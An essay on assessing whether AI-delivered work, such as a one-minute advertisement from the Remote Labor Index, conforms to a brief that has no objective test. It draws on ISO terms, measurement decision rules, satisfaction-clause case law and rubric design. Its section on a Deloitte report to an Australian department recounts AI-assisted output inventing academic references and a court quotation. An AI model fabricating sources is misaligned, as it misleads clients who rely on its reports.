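# Judging Whether Delivered AI Work Meets Its Specification When There Is No Objective Test

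## What it means for delivered work to meet a specification

Conformity assessment means finding out whether a product, service or piece of work meets the requirements set for it. Laboratories, inspectors and regulators often assess things they can measure, such as the length of a steel block or the mercury in a sample of waste water. Clients face the same question when an AI system delivers a report, design, video or legal memo, but for much of that work no measurement can settle it. Someone has to examine the deliverable, the finished work as handed over, and judge whether it meets the requirements.

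*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses real freelance projects to measure how much remote work AI agents can do. In one project, the client wanted about 60 seconds of 2D animation to advertise a firm called Skyline Tree Services. The animation had to use flat design (a style of simple shapes and plain colours), show how the firm cares for trees, and build trust in the brand. It also had to match a recorded voiceover, the only file the client supplied. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows stills from four versions, one by a paid professional and one each by the AI models Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The Center's staff found the newer models' animation smoother and better synchronised with the audio, but concluded that none of the three Fable 5 works on display, including this advertisement, would pass as finished work.

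Which requirement did the advertisement fail? Nobody can answer that without first taking the brief apart.

### Sorting the requirements in the brief

The assessor is the person or AI system that gives the verdict. Some lines of the brief are measured requirements, which the assessor can check by an agreed procedure with a known error. The rest are judged requirements, which means someone has to judge whether the work meets them.

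| Requirement | How an assessor could check it | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 60 seconds long | Read the running time from the file and compare it with a tolerance | Measured, once client and maker agree on the tolerance |
| Uses the supplied voiceover | Compare the audio track with the client's recording | Measured |
| Pictures go with the voice | Time the gap between a spoken word and its picture, after deciding which picture belongs to which word | Part measured, part judged |
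| 2D animation in flat design | Watch it, knowing the style | Judged, though most cases are easy |
| Takes viewers through the tree-care process | Tick off the steps, then judge whether a viewer could follow them | Judged, with a checklist inside it |
| Builds trust in the brand | Watch it and form a view | Judged |

The client asked for a video of *about* 60 seconds. Any video player shows the running time to a fraction of a second, but a 66-second file neither passes nor fails until someone decides how far from 60 seconds is acceptable. A broadcaster with a fixed slot might allow no difference, while a firm that wants a clip for its website might not care. Length becomes a measurable requirement when the client and maker agree on a range, such as 57 to 63 seconds.

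The two rows marked "measured" also cover very little of what the client was paying for. A black screen lasting exactly 60 seconds, with the client's recording playing over it, would satisfy both.

### The vocabulary

Most of the terms come from two international vocabularies, ISO 9000 for quality management and ISO/IEC 17000 for conformity assessment. The fifth edition of ISO 9000, ISO's *Quality management* (2026), replaced the 2015 edition in May 2026. ISO's final draft of *Quality management* (February 2026) defines a requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated, generally implied or obligatory", where "generally implied" refers to custom or common practice. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) has a narrower term, *specified requirement*, for needs and expectations that someone has stated, and a note adds that these can be detailed or general. The definition doesn't limit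 requirements to things that can be measured, so "builds trust in the brand" is as much a specified requirement as a tolerance in millimetres.

A specification is the set of stated requirements for a piece of work, including those in the client's brief and any standard it cites. Conformance means that the deliverable fulfils them. (ISO prefers the term "conformity". The European Union Agency for Railways' glossary reproduces ISO's 2015 definition and lists "conformance" as a synonym that ISO deprecates, though measurement scientists still use it.) Conformance differs from quality, which ISO defines as the *degree* to which an object's inherent characteristics fulfil requirements. One advertisement can build more trust than another, for example, so judging whether an advertisement conforms requires a threshold, which the client did not set.

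Verification checks work against its specified requirements, while validation checks it against its intended use. Electropedia's *verification* (2024), which adopts the ISO wording for electrical engineers, defines verification as confirmation, "through the provision of objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled". *What is the difference between verification and validation*, from Team-NB, an association of the European bodies that certify medical devices, explains that verification checks whether the maker made the device correctly, and validation checks whether the device does what it is meant to do. An assessor would verify the advertisement by going through the brief line by line, and validate it by finding out whether the film helps a tree-care firm attract customers.

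The Skyline brief does not fully separate verification from validation, because the client made part of the intended use, "Builds trust in the brand", a requirement. An assessor therefore cannot finish verifying the work against the brief without doing some validation. The same is true of much commissioned work, such as a memo that has to persuade a board or a manual that has to enable a novice to install a pump. ISO notes that people frequently call a process "special" when they cannot readily or economically validate the conformity of its output. Making a one-minute advertisement could well qualify, since a proper study of whether viewers trust the firm more might cost more than the film.

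Objective evidence is a finding or record that another person can examine. It can be the result of an inspection, an alternative calculation or a review of documents, according to Electropedia. It doesn't have to be a measurement. Inspection is conformity assessment "by observation and judgement", with measurement, testing or gauging added where appropriate, as defined in JCGM 106, the international guide on measurement uncertainty in conformity assessment, which the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) reissued as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012). So an art director who watches the film and writes down that the voice names pruning at second 22 while the picture still shows a handshake has produced evidence. If she writes only "not good enough", she has recorded her verdict without any evidence for it.

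The ISO/IEC vocabulary also classifies checks by who performs them. A check is first-party when the provider of the work performs it, second-party when someone with a user's interest in the work performs it, and third-party when the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the work. A check by an outside body is still first-party if that body acts for the provider and under the provider's control. So when a supplier runs an AI judge (an AI system used as an assessor) over its own drafts, the check is first-party, even if a different company trained the judge.

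### The measured case

Suppose a client orders a metal rod 10.00 mm long, with a tolerance of 0.05 mm either way. The rod meets the specification if its true length is between the tolerance limits, 9.95 and 10.05 mm.

Nobody can observe the true length directly, so an inspector infers it from a micrometer reading, allowing for heat expansion, the instrument's calibration and other factors. The OIML guide divides the test into three operations: measure the property, compare the result with the requirement, and decide what to do next. Inexact readings complicate the comparison, so the guide expresses what the inspector knows after measuring as a probability distribution over the possible true lengths. The standard deviation of that distribution is the standard uncertainty.

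Say the micrometer reads 10.04 mm, with a standard uncertainty of 0.01 mm. The reading is inside the limits by one standard uncertainty, which is not much. The *conformance probability* is the probability, given the measurement, that the true value lies within the tolerance. If a normal distribution centred on the reading describes the inspector's knowledge, and Φ(z) stands for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, then

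P(9.95 ≤ true length ≤ 10.05) = Φ((10.05 − 10.04)/0.01) − Φ((9.95 − 10.04)/0.01) = Φ(1) − Φ(−9) ≈ 0.84.

The lower limit is nine standard uncertainties away and makes no difference. If the inspector accepts this rod, there is a 16% chance that it is too long.

Whether 84% is enough depends on the *decision rule*, which documents how the inspector will allow for uncertainty when accepting or rejecting a rod. Under simple acceptance, the inspector passes any rod whose reading falls within the tolerance. A more careful client might demand a conformance probability of at least 95%. Since 95% of a normal distribution lies below a point 1.645 standard deviations above its mean, the reading must be at least 1.645 × 0.01 mm below the upper tolerance limit of 10.05 mm, which makes the highest acceptable reading about 10.034 mm. The range between this acceptance limit and the tolerance limit is a *guard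 band*, and a matching one sits above the lower tolerance limit.

| Reading (mm) | Conformance probability | Simple acceptance | 95% rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10.03 | 0.98 | accept | accept |
| 10.04 | 0.84 | accept | reject |
| 10.05 | 0.50 | accept | reject |
| 10.06 | 0.16 | reject | reject |

Other rules are in use. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from the United Kingdom's accreditation body, UKAS, includes an example of a two-sided tolerance with a guard band of twice the standard uncertainty, which would lower the rod's acceptance limit to 10.03 mm. The same example gives simple acceptance as an alternative, provided the uncertainty stays below some limit.

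Under either rule, the inspector can make two kinds of error. *False acceptance* passes a rod that does not conform, and *false rejection* fails one that does. If a rod's true length is 10.055 mm, just over the limit, simple acceptance passes it about 31% of the time and the 95% rule less than 2% of the time. If its true length is 10.045 mm, just within the limit, simple acceptance wrongly rejects it about 31% of the time and the 95% rule about 87% of the time. The guard band protects the buyer but causes more of the maker's good rods to be rejected, which is why metrologists speak of consumer's risk and producer's risk. Reducing both risks requires better measurement. Otherwise, where to set the limits depends on how serious the consequences of each error are, and the OIML guide treats this as a business or policy decision for the people who bear those consequences.

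Even here, the verdict depends on what the inspector knew before measuring, as well as on the rod and the instrument. The figure of 0.84 applies when the inspector knew almost nothing about the rod beforehand. If the workshop's past rods average 10.00 mm with a standard deviation of 0.02 mm, Bayes' theorem, the rule for combining earlier knowledge with new data, lowers the best estimate for this rod from 10.04 to 10.032 mm, and the conformance probability rises to about 0.98. If the past rods average 10.06 mm with the same spread, the same reading gives a probability of about 0.75.

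### What a judged requirement lacks

Under the OIML guide, this arithmetic applies to an item with a single measurable property, defined closely enough to have an essentially unique true value. It also requires one or two limits on the permissible values and a measurement result with its uncertainty. A requirement such as "builds trust in the brand" does not meet these conditions.

There is no agreed quantity to measure. An assessor could ask viewers to rate the firm's trustworthiness out of ten, count how many say they would let its crew into their garden, or count telephone calls in the month after the film runs. The advertisement might do well on one of these measures and badly on another. An assessor can use any of them, but choosing one makes the requirement more definite than what the client wrote, and the client may not recognise it as what they meant.

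There is also no reference standard. An inspector who doubts the micrometer can check it against a gauge block whose length another laboratory has measured, with its own uncertainty. Assessors have no advertisement with a certified trust value of 7.0 to check their ratings against. The professional's version of the Skyline film is a reference work, made by a human for the same brief, and is useful for comparison. But it is one of many possible good answers and has no assigned value on any scale, so assessors cannot calibrate against it as a metrologist would with a gauge block.

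Without a quantity and a reference, the size of the error stays unknown. The rod's 0.84 came from a standard uncertainty, which in turn relied on corrections for every recognised systematic effect. An assessor who watches the film and says "I'm 84% sure it conforms" has none of that support for the number. It might still be a good number, but checking would mean comparing many such statements with what turned out to be true, and for a judged requirement the only available comparison is usually another judgement.

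People can instead study two properties of the verdicts. *Reliability* is the extent to which repeated or independent assessments of the same work give the same verdict. *Validity* is the extent to which the verdicts reflect what the specification requires. Validity is a property of the assessments, unlike validation, which is done to the deliverable. High reliability does not guarantee validity. If three assessors all mark the Skyline film down because its pictures look plain, forgetting that the client asked for flat design, their verdicts agree but are not valid.

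Sometimes a specification has no sharp boundary between work that meets it and work that doesn't. A flat-design purist would allow no shading. Many designers would accept a soft shadow under a tree, and fewer would accept a gradient across the sky. At some point the style is no longer flat design, but there may be no fact about exactly where. A better micrometer reduces uncertainty about which side of a sharp limit the rod's true length is on, but an assessor can know every pixel of a borderline drawing and still have no answer. A probability of conformance assumes that the work either conforms or does not. The OIML guide makes this assumption openly, since it deals with items that have only two possible states. For the style of a drawing, the assumption holds in clear cases but fails in borderline ones.

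Measured requirements also involve judgement. Somebody decided that 0.05 mm was the right tolerance for the rod, perhaps by thinking about the hole it has to fit, and somebody chose 95% over 90%. For the rod, people make these choices and write them down before the inspection, so every rod is held to the same standard. An assessor judging the advertisement often makes them while watching, possibly without noticing, and the next assessor makes them differently.

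### Four sources of subjectivity

The word "subjective," which people tend to apply to every requirement that depends on judgment, covers at least four situations that need different remedies.

Vague wording is the easiest problem to resolve. Two assessors who disagree about whether 66 seconds is "about 60" agree about the film but read the brief differently, and one message to the client could settle the dispute. The client could also clarify "takes viewers through the process", which might mean every stage from the first telephone call to the removal of branches, or only the outline. A requirement can be general without being defective, as the ISO/IEC note on detailed and general requirements allows. But a general requirement leaves a decision for later, and if nobody asks the client, the assessor has to make it.

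Clarifying a brief does not remove differences in personal taste. Two assessors can agree on what the brief means and on everything that happens in the film, and one can still dislike the orange without either being mistaken. Taste can also be relevant to conformance. ISO's *Quality management systems* (2015) counts a product's perceived value and benefit to the customer as part of its quality, along with its function and performance. If the brief had said "in colours the owner likes", the owner's taste would have been the requirement, and the only open question would have been whether the owner liked the colours. Taste becomes a problem when assessors apply their own and report the result as a finding about the specification.

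A third kind of disagreement arises because professionals hold work to standards they seldom write down. An animator knows how long a caption must stay on screen for people to read it, but clients don't think to put that in a brief. In another commission on the Center for AI Safety page, a client wanted an existing engagement ring re-created with a different cut of stone. The Center rated Fable 5's design far above earlier AI attempts, but on closer examination called it unprofessional because of a "low-effort rounded prong design" (prongs are the small claws that hold the stone). The brief, as the Center summarises it, doesn't mention prongs. A jeweller would object to this design anyway, while most other people would need a jeweller to point out the problem.

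Such standards look subjective from outside the trade but may be fairly settled within it, and where they are, the solution is to use an assessor who knows the trade. A requirement implied by custom counts as a requirement under ISO's definition, so crude prongs are a breach. Under ISO/IEC's definition, it is a *specified* requirement only if somebody has stated it, perhaps by referring to a trade standard in the brief. A supplier who answers "you never asked for that" is relying on this difference. ISO also mentions in a note that customers may have expectations that are neither stated, implied nor obligatory, and that high satisfaction can depend on meeting them. An assessor who fails the film for missing such expectations may be right that the client will be dissatisfied but wrong that the film doesn't conform.

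Other requirements, such as "builds trust," concern effects on people who will see the film after delivery. Whether those viewers come to trust the firm is a matter of fact that doesn't depend on the assessor's preferences, and a test with real viewers could in principle show it, so it is odd to call the requirement subjective. At delivery, however, the assessor can only forecast. The forecast may be wrong because the assessor misreads the film, because viewers in that town differ from the ones the assessor has in mind, or because a rival's accident makes people suspicious of every tree surgeon that week. Unlike a weather forecaster, who faces similar uncertainty but learns the result the next day, the assessor of an advertisement may never find out whether the forecast was right.

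A single phrase, such as "builds trust", can combine all four sources of disagreement. The brief does not identify the viewers who are to trust Skyline or specify how much more they should trust it. An assessor may find cartoon figures charming or silly. A tree surgeon would notice at once if the climber in the safety scene wore no helmet, and a customer who knows the trade might notice too. The viewers have also not seen the film. If one assessor answers "yes" and another "no", their verdicts alone do not show which of these caused the disagreement, and averaging them would not resolve it. The client could clarify who the viewers are and how much more they should trust Skyline, a qualified assessor could check for the helmet, and a trial screening could reveal something about how viewers would respond.

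### Correct work, conforming work and useful work

A deliverable can be correct in everything it contains and still fail its specification. Suppose a film about pruning is accurate, well drawn and free of spelling mistakes, but runs for three minutes when the specification calls for a different length, or uses new narration instead of the client's recording. An assessor who checks the film only for errors will miss the failure, which shows up only when the film is compared with the requirements. An assessor could easily make the same mistake with a legal memo that states the law accurately but answers a different question from the one the client asked.

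Work can also meet its specification and still fail the client. Suppose Skyline's recording gives a telephone number that the firm gave up last year. An animator who follows the brief exactly will deliver a film that sends callers to a dead number. Or suppose the firm gets nearly all its work from town councils, which buy by tender and don't watch advertisements. The film could be excellent and conform to the brief, yet be of no use. Verification against the brief would not reveal either problem, because the brief itself is at fault. Finding such problems takes validation, or a supplier who asks about the brief before starting.

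Clients can also knowingly accept work that fails its specification. Quality managers call this a concession, which an International Atomic Energy Agency glossary of ISO 9000 terms defines as permission to use or release a product that does not conform to specified requirements. If the Skyline film came in at 66 seconds against an agreed limit of 63, and the owner liked it and had no fixed slot to fill, using it might be sensible, but it would still not conform. An assessor who writes "conforms" because the client will accept the work anyway has not judged it against the specification, and will mislead later readers of the record about what the specification allowed.

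## Whose satisfaction counts when a requirement is a matter of judgement

Skyline's owner asked for an advertisement that builds trust in the brand, but did not say who would decide whether it does. Any trust it builds will come after delivery, so at delivery someone's opinion has to stand in for the viewers'. Until the client and the maker agree whose opinion that is, an assessor cannot tell what would count as evidence. Suppose 200 owners of other small firms watch the advertisement and 180 say they would gladly pay for it. That is strong evidence if the advertisement has to satisfy a reasonable client, but only a hint if it has to satisfy Skyline's owner, whose own dislike of it would outweigh the survey.

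A contract can rely on at least four people or groups, and each calls for different evidence.

| Whose judgement decides | What the assessor must find out | Evidence that bears on it | Evidence that carries little or no weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| This client | Whether Skyline's owner is honestly satisfied | The owner's reaction, earlier remarks, films the owner liked before | Praise from animators or other clients |
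| A reasonable client | Whether a sensible client in Skyline's position would be satisfied | The film's purpose and price, and what similar firms accept | The owner's private dislike of orange |
| The profession | Whether competent animators would call the work up to standard | Trade standards, practitioners' testimony, samples of accepted work | Whether a lay client would notice the fault |
| A named third party | Whether that person approved the work after a proper look | The certificate and the notes of the inspection | Other experts' contrary opinions |

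The same work can pass one of these standards and fail another. A jeweller would reject the ring with the crude prongs, while a sensible customer who knows nothing about prongs might accept it. Courts have long dealt with such conflicts, because contracts often make payment depend on someone's "satisfaction" without defining the word.

### A portrait that only one man could approve

In 1878 the Supreme Court of Michigan decided a dispute over an enlarged picture of Thomas Cranage's late daughter. Jefferson Gibson had asked Cranage to let him make it from a small photograph. Gibson said it had to be a picture that Cranage would like and "recognize as a good picture of his little girl". Cranage described stricter terms, testifying that he need not take the picture or pay for it if it was not "perfectly satisfactory to me in every particular".

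Cranage disliked the finished picture. Gibson tried to learn what was wrong with it, got no clear answer, and sent it back to the artist for changes. The next day Gibson received a letter from Cranage repeating the terms, declining this picture or any similar one, and cancelling the order. When the altered version arrived, Cranage refused to look at it. He examined it during the trial and found the same faults.

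Gibson sued for the price and lost, then lost again on appeal. Marston wrote in *Gibson v. Cranage* that the picture might be excellent and that perhaps Cranage ought to have accepted it, but that under the agreement only Cranage had the right to decide. Marston saw no hardship in holding Gibson to terms he had accepted without fraud or mistake. He also thought that someone who orders a portrait might find it very unsatisfactory without being able to point out the defects.

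The requirement was that Cranage like the picture, so an assessor who inspected it beforehand could only have predicted his reaction. As long as Cranage was honest, he could hardly have rejected it wrongly, because there was no fact beyond his own reaction for him to get wrong.

A client with this kind of power still has to use it honestly. Brewer (2007) explains in *Satisfaction and Posner's Morin Opinion* that lawyers once worried that a client who promises to pay "if satisfied" has promised nothing, which they called an illusory promise. The requirement of good faith gives the promise some content, because a client who is in fact satisfied has to pay, whatever he claims. The maker therefore gets a real chance of pleasing him in return for the work.

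Evidence of bad faith therefore concerns the client more than the work. A client who proudly shows a portrait to his neighbours, then rejects it a week later after losing money, has probably not changed his mind about the likeness. Vague objections are much weaker evidence of bad faith because, as Marston remarked, people may be unable to explain their dislike. Cranage's refusal to look at the altered picture is harder to excuse, since he could not judge what he had not seen. Marston reported the refusal without treating it as bad faith. Cranage had already cancelled the order when he refused, and he still objected when he did look.

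### Section 228 and the factory wall

Few makers of commercial work would knowingly accept Gibson's terms. The usual approach is set out in section 228 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American contract law that the American Law Institute publishes and judges often follow. Under this section, when a client's duty to pay depends on the client's satisfaction, courts should prefer to read the contract as requiring work that would satisfy a reasonable person in the client's position, if it is "practicable" to determine whether such a person would be satisfied.

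This is a preference about how to read a contract, so clear wording can override it. Under an official comment quoted in Brewer, if the agreement leaves no doubt that it requires only honest satisfaction, the client need not pay if he is "honestly, even though unreasonably, dissatisfied".

Lawyers call satisfaction in these contracts a condition, an uncertain event that must happen before a duty falls due. Under the Restatement sections reprinted in Open Casebook's *Breach*, the client need not pay if the condition fails, but the maker has broken a promise only if he also promised that the event would happen. Makers do not usually promise that somebody else will be pleased. A finding that the client was not satisfied can therefore be separate from a finding that the maker broke a promise, although Marston treated them as one.

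In *Morin Building Products Company, Inc. v. Baystone Construction, Inc.*, Posner (1983), a federal appeals judge, applied section 228 to a factory wall. General Motors had hired Baystone to extend a Chevrolet plant in Muncie, Indiana, and Baystone had hired Morin to put up the aluminium walls. The contract specified the alloy and a minimum thickness, which an inspector could check, but it also required a mill finish (unpainted metal) that matched the existing walls, which was a matter of judgement.

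One clause made the decision of General Motors' agent final on matters of "artistic effect", if it was within the terms of the contract documents. A second clause left disputes about quality strictly to the owner, whose decision was to be based on the requirement that all work be first class, without considering what was usual in other buildings.

Morin's walls did not look uniform when seen from an acute angle in bright sunlight, and the agent rejected them. Baystone hired another subcontractor to replace them and refused to pay Morin the remaining $23,000. Morin sued. The trial judge told the jury to ask whether the owner, as a reasonable person, should have been satisfied, not whether the owner actually was. Morin won, and Baystone appealed against that instruction. A successful appeal would have led to a new trial on whether the agent was really dissatisfied.

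Posner compared the wall with two imaginary purchases. If the manager of a steel plant rejected a shipment of pig iron because the pieces were not pretty, a court would ask what a reasonable buyer would do, even if the contract left acceptability to the owner. Someone who orders a portrait wants to please himself, not "a jury of connoisseurs". The wall was closer to the pig iron, because people do not usually build factories to be beautiful. The trade also defines mill-finish sheet as "having a nonuniform finish", and a buyer who wanted a uniform surface would probably have ordered painted siding.

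Posner doubted that anyone had meant the two clauses, numbers 17 and 35 in standard forms, to cover the look of a bare factory wall. If Morin had knowingly accepted a standard of uniformity that may have been unattainable, it would have charged more for the risk. General Motors had little reason to pay extra for a right of rejection it hardly needed. Posner upheld the verdict, but added that if the parties had intended to let the agent reject the walls on personal taste, even an unreasonable rejection would have been proper.

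Some courts apply only the good-faith test, whatever the work is. According to Page's old treatise, *The Law Of Contracts*, most courts are strongly inclined to ask whether a reasonable person would be satisfied, except in matters of personal taste.

Deciding what counts as "personal taste" is also difficult. An Indiana decision that Posner quotes applies the reasonable-person test to contracts involving commercial quality, fitness or mechanical usefulness, and the good-faith test to those involving "personal aesthetics or fancy". Brewer points out that many objects belong in both groups, such as the furniture and buildings of the Bauhaus, the German design school. If a contract for a Bauhaus chair has a satisfaction clause, the Indiana rules require both tests, although a court can use only one. Section 228 of the Restatement avoids this contradiction because it depends on whether a court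 can work out if a reasonable person would be satisfied, not on the type of object. Skyline's film is also both useful and decorative, so the Restatement's approach suits it better. An assessor could even apply that approach separately to each line of the brief.

### Imagining the reasonable client

The reasonable client is hypothetical, so an assessor has to imagine what she would accept. A sceptic can object that the assessor's own preferences shape the answer, so the standard only moves the subjectivity from the client to the assessor, whereas Cranage was at least the person paying for the work. The objection also applies outside the courts, since the Remote Labor Index uses the same test of whether a reasonable client would accept the work.

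Posner's opinion gives the sceptic some support. He wrote of his own account that "all this is conjecture", and admitted that he did not know how much General Motors cared about appearance or how difficult a uniform finish would have been. Partly for that reason, he deferred to the trial judge, an experienced Indiana lawyer.

Brewer disagrees with Posner about what General Motors would have wanted. He sees no reason why a company should care less about condition 17 than about condition 3, or fill a form it uses repeatedly with terms that do not matter to it. A standard form is a convenient way to shift risk onto suppliers, and a powerful buyer may manage this without paying extra. Posner cited no prices from comparable contracts to show otherwise. He also quoted the clause about what is usual in other buildings but never returned to it. To Brewer, that clause seems designed to block arguments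 like Posner's, which rely on what sensible buyers and builders normally do.

Brewer mainly disputes which standard the parties chose, while the jury had to apply the standard to the wall. But both tasks involve imagining an owner, so the sceptic can raise the objection against either.

But facts constrain this imagining. Both sides could point to the trade's definition of mill finish, the purpose of the building and the option of painted siding. There was even evidence that the replacement walls, which General Motors accepted, showed the same stripes in the same light. Either side could challenge any of this. Brewer's complaint about prices supports the same point, because he names evidence that would have helped and suggests that Posner could have sent the case back for a finding on it. In Cranage's case, by contrast, a survey of prices or trade customs could not have shown whether he liked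 his portrait.

Under the reasonable-client standard, an assessor can also be wrong. If she fails Skyline's film because she hates orange, someone else can identify the mistake, because her own taste is irrelevant. Under a contract like Cranage's, the owner can reject the film for the same reason without being mistaken.

This reply holds only where there is evidence to go on. Jurors asked how a reasonable father would respond to a portrait of his dead daughter could do little except consult their own feelings, so the sceptic is right about that case. Section 228 excludes such cases by applying the reasonable-person test only where it is "practicable". Skyline's film falls between the portrait and the wall. Any sensible tree-care firm would want the pictures to match the narration, but whether it would find the cartoon figures charming is close to pure taste. An assessor can at least describe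 the client she has in mind, including the budget, audience and intended use, so that the real client can correct the description. Her verdict will probably still reflect some of her own taste.

### Giving a named person the final word

Parties who foresee this argument can appoint someone to settle it. Building contracts often make payment depend on a certificate from an architect or engineer. In an expert determination, the parties choose an expert to decide a question and agree in advance to be bound by the answer.

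In an example from the Restatement sections that Open Casebook reprints, A repairs B's building for $20,000, payable when B's architect, C, is satisfied and issues a certificate.

| What C does | Does B have to pay? |
| --- | --- |
| Is honestly dissatisfied and explains why, though other experts find the work satisfactory | No, even if C is being unreasonable |
| Admits to being satisfied but withholds the certificate | Yes |
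| Makes no proper inspection and gives no reasons | Yes, if C ought reasonably to have been satisfied |
| Refuses because of a gross mistake about the facts | Yes, if C ought reasonably to have been satisfied |

In the first case, other experts' disagreement with C does not help A, because A agreed to rely on C's honest judgement. In the last two cases, C has not exercised the judgement the parties bargained for, so a court applies the reasonable-person test instead. Courts disagree about how serious a mistake must be before they disregard a certificate, according to Chest of Books' *Mistake On Part Of Architect Or Engineer*, a treatise extract. A mere difference of opinion between the architect and the judge or jury is not enough.

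The person with the final word need not be neutral. A note by the law firm Severson describes three landowners who settled a lawsuit by agreeing that each would repair a mudslide on his own land and obtain a report from his own engineer or geologist that the work substantially complied with the agreed plans. One engineer's favourable report barred a neighbour's suit, since a decision of this kind binds the parties unless there is bad faith, fraud or gross negligence. The neighbour was bound even though the engineer worked for the side whose repairs he assessed, which makes the check look much more like a first-party check than an independent one.

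That engineer could have been wrong, because the repairs either substantially complied with the landowners' plans or did not, whatever the engineer reported. But if a contract requires only C's honest satisfaction, there is no separate standard for C to misapply. Many contracts do not clearly distinguish the two, so an assessor who reads "to the architect's satisfaction" has to work out whether the architect's opinion is the requirement or only the agreed way of checking a separate requirement.

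The buyer and the maker of the 10 mm rod could likewise agree to treat one inspector's measurement as final. If the inspector's micrometer read 10.04 mm when the true length was 10.055 mm, the buyer would have to accept the rod and bear the cost of the error, but the rod would still be outside its tolerance.

An AI judge could take the architect's place in such a contract, though some of the safeguards would need rewriting. An auditor could check whether the system had opened every file or misread a date, much as a court asks whether C inspected the work and had the facts right. The test of whether C is "honestly dissatisfied" has no obvious counterpart for an AI judge, so the parties would need to agree on other grounds for setting a verdict aside.

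### The Deloitte Australia report

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the scheme for penalising jobseekers who do not meet their obligations. Chris Rudge, a university researcher in health and welfare law, later alerted the media to errors in the final report, dated 4 July 2025 (Fortune, 2025; Newsday, 2025). In October Deloitte agreed to a partial refund and admitted using AI in producing the report (Tadros and Karp, 2025, *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*). Tadros and Karp counted three nonexistent academic references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. A corrected version omitted more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes.

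Anyone who checked the sources could have found these faults, so the question of whose satisfaction counts does not arise for them. Emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released under freedom-of-information law show that a journalist had found that the report attributed words to a judge in *Amato*, a case about welfare debts, and placed them in paragraphs 25 and 26 of her orders. The orders contained neither the words nor those paragraphs. The report also misspelt the judge's name and, in three places, gave the case the citation of an unrelated migration case.

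The released documents include a table that marks each reference as "Accurate" or "Review required". One reference swapped the first names of an article's two authors, and another credited a Senate report to the wrong committee. Several notes read "Unable to find", which is weaker evidence of invention than the missing paragraphs in *Amato*, because an obscure document can be as hard to find as an invented one. The table also marks some interview records as accurate, but Deloitte held these on file and an outside reader could not check them.

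Officials had looked at the footnotes before delivery. On 1 July, three days before the date of the final report, the department sent Deloitte a list of twelve "initial formatting issues", nine about broken links and three about page numbers. None of the issues concerned whether a source existed or supported the sentence citing it, which requires a different check from testing whether a link opens.

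Correcting a reference may still leave a judgement to make. According to the invented quotation, the burden was on officials to show, with evidence, that a person owed a debt. Once it is deleted, someone who knows welfare law has to decide whether the surrounding argument holds without it. A reference check can settle even less about the quality of the advice as a whole. A report can misunderstand the scheme even if every footnote is accurate. It can also reach a sound conclusion despite invented footnotes, though readers then have less reason to trust it.

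Assessing the advice would require one of the four standards. The department's secretary could say whether it satisfied her. A panel of officials from other agencies could consider whether a reasonable department would have accepted it, and specialists in assurance or administrative law could compare it with good practice in their fields. Deloitte's chief executive, Joanne Gorton, conceded in a letter of apology (Deloitte, 2025) that the report had fallen short of the standards the department would rightly expect and those the firm sets for itself. A report could meet the client's standard and miss the firm's, or the reverse. Gorton also accepted that Deloitte had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes, but she did not separate faults in the references from faults in the advice.

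The refund does not distinguish between them either. A department spokesperson told CFO Dive that Deloitte returned just over A$97,000. That is about 22% of the original contract value. The department could regard it as the price of the false references, compensation for weaker advice, or a way to end an embarrassing dispute.

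## Turning a brief into criteria that can be judged

Suppose Skyline's owner and the animator agree that the film has to satisfy a reasonable client. The assessor still has to decide what that client would look for. She can write this down as a rubric, a list of criteria that each cover one part of the brief. At every step in writing it, she could change what the client asked for.

### From the brief to a rubric

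She begins by copying each requirement in the client's own words. Mazeika and colleagues print a shortened version of the brief beside a failed AI attempt. That version lists the subjects (trimming, pruning, stump removal and tree health) and style features such as smooth transitions.

Next, the assessor adds what the client implied. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI models write and apply rubrics, gives the example of a walking tour for elderly people, which needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if nobody mentions them. In a film about tree surgeons, the climbers should wear helmets. The assessor should note the source of each addition and leave out any she can't trace to the brief or a custom of the trade.

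Some requirements combine two separate ones. "Match the voiceover" means that the film must use the client's recording and that the pictures must fit the words. A film could use the recording while its pictures lag behind, or fit its pictures to a different narration. A single yes-or-no answer would hide which half had failed. Splitting the requirement avoids this, but if somebody later counts the passes, the voiceover will count twice as much as trust.

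Each criterion then needs a pass condition, the minimum that would be good enough. For the length, this is the agreed range of 57 to 63 seconds. For a requirement that needs judgment, it is a description of the minimum acceptable result, which the client should ideally approve before work starts.

Finally, she marks the essential criteria, which the work must meet to be accepted. Since conformance means fulfilling the requirements, a criterion is optional only if the client considers it a preference. For example, Skyline's owner might like smooth transitions but not want to reject a film over one abrupt cut.

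| Criterion | Basis | Pass condition | Essential? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | Brief | 57 to 63 seconds | Yes |
| Recording | Brief | The client's voiceover plays in full | Yes |
| Pictures fit the words | Brief | Each picture shows what the voice is describing, with no lag a viewer would notice | Yes |
| Style | Brief | An animator would call it 2D flat design; soft shadows are allowed | Yes |
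| Process | Brief | A first-time viewer could say what the crew does in each of the four services | Yes |
| Safe working | Trade custom | Nobody climbs or cuts without the usual protective gear | Yes |
| Trust | Brief | A sensible client would expect local homeowners to trust Skyline more after watching | Yes |
| Transitions | Brief | No cut that a viewer would find jarring | No, if the owner confirms it |

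### What "builds trust" loses on the way

The assessor could have chosen other pass conditions for trust. The versions below run from the client's words to a condition someone could check with a stopwatch.

| Version | How to check it | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The film builds trust in the brand | No agreed way | Nothing yet |
| Local homeowners trust Skyline more after seeing the film | Follow homeowners over several months | Other people whose trust matters, such as councils and existing customers |
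| Homeowners who watch it once rate Skyline as more trustworthy than homeowners who don't | Trial screening | Whether the trust lasts, and whether anyone hires the firm |
| A sensible client would expect homeowners to trust Skyline more | Assessor watches the film | The homeowners, whose reactions she now has to predict |
| The crew wear safety gear, greet the customer and clear up afterwards | Tick off three items | Any effect on the viewer |
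| The words "fully insured" stay on screen for three seconds | Stopwatch | Nearly everything, including whether the firm is insured |

Each row of the table is easier to check than the one above it, but the answer is less useful. A film could pass every item in the fifth row and still make the crew look untrustworthy.

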